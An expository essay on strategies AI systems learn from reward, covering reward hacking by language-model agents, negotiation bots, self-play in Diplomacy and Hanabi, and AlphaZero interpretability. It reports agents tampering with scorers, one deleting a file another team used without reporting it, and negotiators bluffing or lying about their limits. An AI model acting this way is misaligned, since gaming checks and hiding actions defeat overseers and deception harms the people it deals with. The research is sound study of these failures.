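OpenAI suggested other remedies, including having the agent imitate people, since nearly everyone tries to finish the race. Imitation would probably have kept the boat on course, but it would also have taught TD-Gammon to slot, as the experts did, instead of letting it find a better opening.

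### The same fault in agents today

Reward misspecification now matters most for language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), published by TechCrunch on 1 December, describes new reward-hacking tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. An agent can fail by tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

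OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent. The differences between the best models are uncertain. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would make 125 attempts, and 0.8 percent would be a single case. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

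Gray Swan says the rate of cheating should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent cheats on 4.1 percent of opportunities, and each is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 20 opportunities is about 57 percent.

The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 percent and Grok had a rate of 78 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

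Neither test shows that training by reward caused the cheating, because the models differ in many other ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes a closer comparison, giving the same tasks to closely related models trained with and without reinforcement learning. Those trained with it showed more reward hacking. Across all 13 models tested, the rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, so training by reward does not always produce a high rate.

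### Why famous cases are a poor guide

People could soon explain most of these strategies without following the calculations inside a neural network. Fan Hui made sense of move 37 within seconds, and the scoring rule explains why the boat circled. Box surfing is easy to understand for anyone who knows how the simulator handles movement.

People can know that a strategy works before they know why. Backgammon experts accepted TD-Gammon's answer to Sylvester's position largely because they trusted rollouts. Explaining one move also doesn't necessarily teach someone to find similar moves, so later researchers tested whether chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero.

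The well-known cases may also make learned strategies look easier to explain than they usually are, because explainable strategies make good stories and observers may dismiss the ones nobody understands as mistakes.

Looking only at successes also hides failed attempts to cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how evaluators searched for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model. On one set of tasks, they began by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. They found reward hacking in three families of tasks, then examined every run in those families. This revealed far more attempts, because many had failed and so had not scored highly. Many of the high-scoring runs involved no cheating.

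Famous examples leave out the ordinary behaviour that these systems also learned. TD-Gammon's first discoveries were elementary tactics, such as hitting blots and avoiding exposed checkers. Even the self-taught AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves about half the time. To estimate how often reward produces unfamiliar strategies, researchers would need experts to judge a random sample of decisions from many systems, including little-known ones.

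## What happens when the task is negotiating with people?

Unlike a Go player, a negotiator gets nothing unless the other side agrees, and people sometimes turn down a deal that would have left them better off. An agent trained by reward therefore has to behave in ways that people will accept. However, it usually practises with another program, because few developers can pay people to hold thousands of conversations with it.

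### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages, and each then separately records the split they agreed on. If the two records differ, or the players give up after ten turns, both score 0. The researchers chose values that never let both players score 10.

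The researchers, at Facebook and Georgia Tech, paid people on an online job marketplace to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues. They first trained a network to imitate these dialogues by predicting each word and the final split. The agent wrote fluent English, but 76 percent of the messages it sent when playing against itself appeared word for word in the human data. It also compromised too readily.

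They then trained a copy of the imitation model by reward, comparing the points it earned in each practice conversation with its running average. The copy practiced with the original model, which stayed fixed. After every four reward updates, they made one update on the human dialogues to keep the copy's English intact.

Some agents also used a form of lookahead search. For each message, the agent generated 10 candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

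The table gives average scores, with the agent's score first. A failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Agent | With the imitation model | With people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward, with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

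The reward-trained agent easily beat the imitation model, but it scored lower than that model when negotiating with people (4.3 against 4.7). With planning added, it outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, mainly because their scores were so low. This version averaged 8.0 points in the deals it completed, 29 percent more than the imitation model's 6.2, but it completed 25 percent fewer deals, which cancelled the gain.

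Lewis and colleagues' claim that agents trained by reward outperform imitation in negotiations with people is true only of completed deals, where reward alone raised the average score from 6.2 to 6.4. When failed negotiations are included, the only agent that improved on plain imitation was one that added planning without any training by reward.

The transcripts help explain the failures. Agents trained or guided by reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model often gave in, but many people preferred to score nothing rather than give in. The agent with both reward and planning also often opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, so the simulated partner seldom objected to what followed.

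The problem was the practice partner, which was a poor substitute for a person. The agent had learned to exploit one program, as the adversary that beat KataGo had. The reward was sound, because the designers did want points.

### Conceding what was never wanted

Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then "compromised" by giving the item up. Facebook wrote in its announcement that nobody had programmed this tactic.

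Suppose two players, A and B, have three books, two hats and a ball to divide. The items are worth these points each:

| | Book | Hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If A takes the hats and B takes everything else, each scores 8. But A can start by demanding the books, which are worth 6 of B's 10 points. If A then reluctantly gives up the books in return for the hats and the ball, A scores 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6.

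Both splits produce 16 points in total, so the bluff only moves two points from B to A if B accepts. Points are lost if B walks away. If the honest split would always succeed, the bluff raises A's average score only if it fails less than 20 percent of the time, because 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The published example is less clear-cut. The agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It offered a person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and got them. It scored 10, but it might have scored the same by asking for the hats at the start. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the tactic appeared or how much it added to scores.

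The researchers describe the agents as having learned to deceive. The messages were misleading, but an agent could learn to send them without representing what its partner believed, because training only had to favour openings that led to good deals. Imitation alone would seldom have produced such messages, because the people in the dataset were mostly honest.

### Drifting away from English

In some early experiments, both agents learned at the same time, and their messages stopped resembling English. One agent would write "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else", according to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026).

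This could happen because the reward depended on the final split, not the wording. If one agent starts to repeat a word to show how many items it wants, and the other learns to read the repetition that way, neither loses any points. When only one agent learns, its partner still responds as it did after training on human dialogues, so a private code is unlikely to work.

It is unclear how much of a code the agents had. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that agents might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The research paper mentions the drift only briefly and does not decode it. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register (*Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, 2017) that agents in such narrow tasks develop very simple signals that never amount to a language.

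That summer, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. The team had stopped those experiments because it wanted agents that could negotiate with people. It then trained the agent against a partner that stayed fixed, and mixed human dialogues into the training.

These measures did not remove the drift entirely. The reward-trained agent was worse than the imitation model at predicting held-out human messages. Its *perplexity*, the effective number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitation model. Some of that difference may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

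### Why self-play is safer in zero-sum games

Go and chess are two-player *zero-sum* games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose one self-play run finds the equilibrium (a, b) and a separate run finds (a′, b′). Let u(a, b) be what the first player wins on average when the first player uses a and the second uses b.

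Now pair a from one run with b′ from the other. The second player could not gain by switching from b to b′, so the first player wins at least as much as before: u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b). The first player could not gain by switching from a′ to a, so u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′). Together,

u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′).

Swapping the roles of the two runs gives u(a′, b′) ≤ u(a′, b) ≤ u(a, b), so all four numbers are equal and strategies from separate runs are interchangeable. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least this result against anyone, including a person whose style never came up in training. Programs such as KataGo only approximate an equilibrium.

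Bargaining has no such guarantee. Suppose two players each demand a share of 10 points, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Demands of 5 and 5 form an equilibrium, and so do demands of 8 and 2. If one training run settles on the first and another on the second, every player has learned the best possible reply to its own training partner. But when a player who demands 8 is paired with one from the other run who demands 5, the total is 13 and neither gets anything.

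Players who want exactly the same outcome can still fail to coordinate, most clearly when they don't share a language. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that cooperative agents trained from scratch, and able to message each other freely, would almost certainly not settle on English, however long they trained. People use only a few of the many conventions that would work, and nothing in self-play leads agents to those few. Self-play can still do well in games with more than two players if cooperation matters little, as Pluribus showed in six-player poker.

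### Hanabi with an AI teammate

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to play cards in the right order. They can see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Experienced players rely on conventions, so a hint about a card's colour may also mean "play this now".

Learned agents invent conventions too. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired agents from independent training runs, and the teams scored only slightly above zero out of a possible 25. The agents were trained with the same methods and differed mainly in which conventions each run happened to reach.

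In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paired people with a learned agent whose training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar teammates. Each participant played one series of games with this agent and another with a bot that followed hand-written rules, without knowing which was which.

Scores with the learned agent and with the bot were not statistically different, but participants strongly disliked the learned agent, according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*. They found its unfamiliar behaviour unpredictable and did not trust it, even when the team scored well. The experiment compared one learned agent with one bot, so it does not show how people respond to learned agents in general.

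A follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), covered a wider range of agents, including several trained by reinforcement learning. It found that the team's score only weakly predicted which teammates people liked. A reward based on the score alone would therefore leave out much of what people want from a teammate.

Practice with people would expose an agent to their conventions, but *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that developers rarely have enough human players to replace millions of games of self-play. A model of human behaviour can stand in for the human players. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in the board game Diplomacy.

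### Diplomacy without human examples

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Only one player can win outright, but players need allies to make much progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

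DORA was the first agent to learn seven-player no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also describes a version trained on a zero-sum two-player variant, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, this version averaged 78 percent of the points after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90 percent of the games between them, so even in the two-player game self-play had not reached an exact equilibrium.

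With seven players, the average score is one seventh, or 14.3 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues placed a single agent among six copies of another:

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did worse than average when playing among copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human games and plans one turn ahead. A lone SearchBot was almost helpless among DORAs. A general lack of skill cannot explain both results. The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Each run had apparently reached its own equilibrium, as in the game of demands.

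Starting from human play helped but did not solve the problem. Another agent began self-play with networks trained on human games, and throughout training it chose its candidate moves from the human-trained network. It scored 36.3 percent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 percent among six DORAs. It had also moved away from human play, and its first choice matched only 37.8 percent of people's orders, compared with 29.1 percent for DORA.

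### A penalty for departing from human play

*Human-regularised learning* adds a penalty to the reward whenever the agent departs from a model of human behaviour. The method grew out of piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first used for planning during play. Let τ(a) be the probability that an imitation model gives to action a, π(a) the agent's own probability, and Q(a) the expected reward. The agent maximises

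Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the agent acts exactly as the imitation model would and grows as the agent favours actions people rarely take. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

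π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90 percent of the time, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), but only the second earns a reward, so Q = (0, 1).

| λ | Weight of first action | Weight of second action | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 | 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.272 | (0.77, 0.23) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 | 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.84 | (0.06, 0.94) |

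The agent mostly follows human habit with the larger penalty and mostly takes the better action with the smaller one. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. The agent can still choose a very rare action if it is good enough. If people choose an action once in 10,000 times, as AlphaGo estimated for move 37, and it earns 1 more than the usual choice, then at λ = 0.1 the agent picks it about 69 percent of the time.

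In Diplomacy, a mild penalty made the agent play better and more like a human. Jacob and colleagues tested each agent against six copies of the imitation model. At λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5 percent higher than ordinary search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6 percent better. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much as that model. The gain in strength over ordinary search was small. Among a mixed group of agents, the mildly penalised agent scored 32.9 percent and the version without the penalty scored 31.3 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

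It makes sense that a model of human habits would give an agent an advantage in this game, because the value of a move depends on what the other six players do. The model helps the agent notice when a plan is worthless because it relies on support that an ally would never think of giving.

Jacob and colleagues also combined search with human-trained networks in chess and Go. Most search settings improved both strength and the prediction of human moves, and with some, the program won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without search. In Go, accuracy in predicting professionals' moves rose from 57.8 to as much as 58.5 percent. These gains were over pure imitation, so they show that planning helps to model people who plan, but not that playing like a person makes a program stronger at Go.

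### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues trained their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, by building the penalty into self-play. Each simulated player draws its λ at random. The higher the value, the closer the player keeps to human habits and the less freely it pursues reward. Diplodocus uses a low value when choosing its own moves. It therefore plans for opponents who behave somewhat like people, while remaining fairly free to choose the best reply.

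The comparison agent, BRBot, learned to earn as much as possible against fixed imitation models, much as the Facebook negotiator had. An agent trained this way can learn to rely on mistakes that the imitation model makes but people don't.

Both designs, along with DORA, entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid by the hour so that people had less reason to collude. Among the 43 people and agents with at least five games, the agents placed as follows:

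| Agent | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1st | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3rd | 26% |
| BRBot | 6th | 23% |
| DORA | 32nd | 13% |

"High" and "Low" refer to the range of penalties in training. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The difference between the designs was clearer in a larger test against other programs, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent.

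Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the partner they would most like to have. One complained that DORA did not allow for vindictiveness and kept playing as if people would make the best move. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak. A third thought that, although it stayed near human play, it made some moves that a person would not make but that were stronger than a person's.

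Cicero, which Meta introduced later in 2022, played the full game, including private conversations. A planning module descended from piKL chose its moves, and a language model trained on human players' messages wrote text to fit the plan. Reward influenced what Cicero tried to achieve, but it learned its English by imitation. Its developers reported in *Science* that, over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

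### Language models that haggle

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train general language models to bargain. These models already write good English, so they don't have to learn it from a few thousand dialogues. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. This suits bargaining because a result that is excellent in one situation may be poor in another. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers with reinforcement learning and compares models of different sizes.

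Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on 802 real products. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they agree on a price of $35, the buyer's reward is 15/20 = 0.75. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. In some cases the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, so the best result is no deal. The seller was a fixed copy of the model that the buyer started from, and the software prevented it from selling below cost.

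The buyer's strategy changed several times over 60 rounds of training. At first it opened close to its budget. By round 12 it had learned to open very low, but it could not yet defend such offers, and the seller often refused to deal between rounds 12 and 20. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and deals became more common again. After round 30 it lowered them again, but about 90 percent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

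Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. Conversations also became longer, so persistence may explain part of it. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. After training, it opened at $10, moved up to $30, and falsely told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted. As with the hats and books, the reward depended only on the deal, with no penalty for false statements.

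On 128 products held back from training, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training for the task, averaged 0.40. Both reached a deal about 92 percent of the time. The trained buyer also scored higher when the researchers told the seller to beg (0.70 against 0.38) or to be insulting (0.50 against 0.13).

It then faced a seller it had not trained with, GPT-5.4. Its average reward was 0.41, more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer, but it closed only 75 percent of the possible deals, compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.4. The Facebook agents had shown the same pattern with people, winning more from each deal but closing fewer deals. Here the better terms more than made up for the lost deals, but both sellers were language models, and a person might be quicker to walk away from a buyer who offers $10 for a $70 product.

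## Can people come to understand the learned strategies?

People can easily see why a buyer who opens at $10 and raises the offer slowly gets a good price. The best moves of chess and Go programs are often harder to understand. Sometimes the idea behind a move is new, and people can learn it once they have seen it, as backgammon players learned to split their rear checkers. In other cases, whether a move is right may depend on more details of the position than anyone can keep track of.

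### Human ideas in AlphaZero's network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked in AlphaZero's network for ideas that human chess players use, although it was never trained on human games.

For each position, every one of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, known as activations. A *linear probe* tries to work out a concept from one layer's activations z₁, z₂ and so on, using a weighted sum:

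estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The researchers left the network unchanged and adjusted only the weights w and the constant b, using up to 100,000 positions from human games for which they had calculated the right answer. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. They then tested the probe on other positions. A formula this simple can't work out much chess on its own, so if the probe succeeds, the network has probably done most of the calculation already.

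Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions using human-written formulas for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. For comparison, they ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. Those probes did badly on many concepts, so training had made information about them easier to extract.

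A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation rose above 0.75 in the middle layers after 64,000 training steps, according to an earlier version of the paper by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021).

Many concepts became much easier to detect at around 32,000 steps, just 3 percent of the way through a million-step run. The network started playing standard opening moves at about the same time. The researchers estimated how much it valued each piece by fitting a formula that predicted its value estimates from the difference in piece counts. After 128,000 steps, the piece values were close to those that beginners learn from books.

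Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material and the version from step 32,000 a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between them. Beyond step 32,000, he saw the main improvement in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed.

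The match with human ideas was incomplete. Probes failed to detect some concepts, many of them about pawns, though the penalty on the weights may have hidden these. Stockfish's measure of material became harder to recover from the later layers as training went on. Another method found patterns in those layers, but most of them remain unexplained.

AlphaZero's choice of first moves also developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all early recorded human games begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players broadened their choices over the centuries. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 possible first moves alike, then narrowed them down. Separate training runs could settle on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two runs gave about 90 percent probability to one reply, and two others gave nearly as much to another. Experts consider the two replies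 about equally good.

### A concept the network stores may not be one it uses

In the faulty version of the counter game, the screen turns green whenever taking one counter wins, which happens when the pile is one more than a multiple of three. A probe for this property of the pile would succeed on a network that recorded only the colour of the screen. Testing the probe on new positions wouldn't expose the mistake if the screen still had the same bug. A network may also represent a concept correctly but not use it when choosing a move.

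A better test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues note that this is difficult because the altered activations may be unlike any that real positions produce, which may make the network's later calculations meaningless.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports a test of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The researchers altered the network's activations one square at a time. Altering the squares where pieces would land in certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, so in some positions it does use information about later moves. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), probes detected information about the opponent's moves, but altering activations gave no conclusive evidence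 that the network used it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead even when it works.

Careful study of behaviour can also reveal strategies that the score does not show. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained an agent to find food and water and avoid predators in a simulated landscape. In each new landscape, the agent first explored in loops that returned to its starting point, then mostly travelled directly between food patches it had found, much as foraging insects do. The researchers had not expected this, because the reward did not specifically encourage exploration. They noticed it only by dividing long records of the agent's movements into segments.

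They could also use the agent's internal activity to predict where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, which they interpret as a sign of planning. As with the chess probes, this doesn't show that the agent uses the information to decide where to go.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

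The researchers started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something learned late in training. For each position, they used AlphaZero's lookahead search to get the line of play it rated best and some inferior lines. They looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights for which the weighted sum of the activations is higher along the best line than along the inferior ones. They favoured vectors with few non-zero weights.

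Suppose a layer has only three activations. Along the best line they are (3, 1, 0) and then (4, 1, 1), and along an inferior line they are (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) works because its dot product with the activations is higher along the best line at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2.

Such a vector might describe only one position, or something every player knows. The researchers therefore applied two filters:

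- **Teachability.** They found other positions where the same vector separated good lines from bad ones. An early version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of these positions, trained on some of them and took a test on the rest. It had to improve. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

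About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. An idea that passes the second filter is rare in human games, but it isn't necessarily hard for people to understand.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers had randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round.

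| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues write that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total includes the study phase, so each percentage rests on only 12 to 16 answers. The first grandmaster's result is the most convincing. All five of the puzzles this grandmaster solved were in the second set, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time if studying had made no difference. An improvement as large as the second grandmaster's would happen by chance about one time in five. The fourth solved only one more puzzle than before.

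Across all four, the share of solved puzzles rose from 25 to 47 percent. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games, so it's impossible to tell whether the players learned the particular concepts or only learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think that such experienced players already look for strange moves. They did make this kind of comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which improved more after training on a concept's examples than on random positions.

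The study also counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The scores therefore measure agreement with one program, and a grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have received no credit. Separate runs of AlphaZero chose different moves in the Ruy Lopez, so its choice isn't always the only good one. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

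### What the grandmasters learned and missed

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to attack a knight. Black advanced a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although AlphaZero appears to have wasted a move, the pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

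Players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The combination in this position surprised them, but a person can follow it once someone points it out. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster correctly explained what AlphaZero's quiet queen move achieved but called the pawn sacrifice it prepared "not natural".

Explaining a single solution is easier than saying what the puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces, but warn that their description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, which suggests that the grandmaster could apply some of the idea to new positions without a clear verbal rule.

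Players' scores stayed the same on three of the 13 concepts and fell on two. Each concept had only four puzzles, so a single unusually hard one could produce such a result. The scores don't show that those concepts are beyond human understanding, especially since the players had limited time and couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their own moves. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), newer models can explain their moves in English, which might help if the explanations are accurate.

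### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have been studying with superhuman programs since about 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to score each move:

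quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo estimates a 52 percent chance of winning after its own move and 49 percent after the professional's move, the professional's move scores 97. The average quality of professional moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016, then rose sharply.

The researchers also recorded when each game first differed from every earlier game in the collection. This point normally comes later as the collection grows, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was only 0.09 points. Move quality rose by about 0.60 points for familiar moves and 1.11 for new ones.

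Memorising the program's usual openings could explain some of this improvement, but it cannot explain all of it. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Replies to an opponent who departed from the program's recommendation had also improved, as had moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

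These results don't prove that studying AI caused the change. Every professional lived through the same events, so there is no comparison group, and the researchers say it is still unclear whether new ideas led to better moves. KataGo is much stronger than the players it scored, but its judgments also have blind spots.

The burst of novelty may not have lasted. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that superhuman AI disrupted opening play only modestly and briefly when compared with four centuries of recorded games. The diversity of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo. This doesn't contradict the rise in quality, because players can improve while their openings become more alike.

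*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines whether professionals now play more complicated positions. It represents each board as a network whose nodes are groups of stones and contested areas. Two nodes have a strong link if a stone placed at random tends to change KataGo's forecast of who will control both. The paper measures "tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which grows when many nodes depend on one another. For example, two nodes joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, while three nodes all joined to each other at that strength have a tension of 2w.

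Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. The rise started well before AlphaGo, when older Go programs were improving. Since 2016, professionals have come close to the level of Leela Zero, a self-taught program, in the middle of the game. They have learned to enter tense positions, but their error rate still climbs as the fights accumulate, while that of the strong programs remains low.

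### Chess endings computed without learning

Chess endgame tables can test whether reward is what makes these strategies hard to understand. They list the best moves for every position with a small number of pieces, and they are computed without neural networks, self-play or trial and error. If reward were the cause, the tables' perfect play should be easier to follow.

A computer builds a table by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. A position is won if the player can move to a lost position, and lost if every move gives the opponent a won position. Repeating these steps shows who wins and in how many moves. The same method solves the counter game. A player facing no counters has lost, so piles of one and two are won, three is lost, four and five are won, and so on.

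The whole table for the counter game reduces to one short rule, which is to leave a multiple of three. Nobody has found comparably short rules for many chess endings. With seven pieces on the board, some wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence, and grandmasters can't explain why long stretches of those moves are necessary. The moves seem aimless until the position suddenly becomes one that a person can recognise as winning. A reader can confirm that any move in the table for such an ending is best and still learn no general plan from it.

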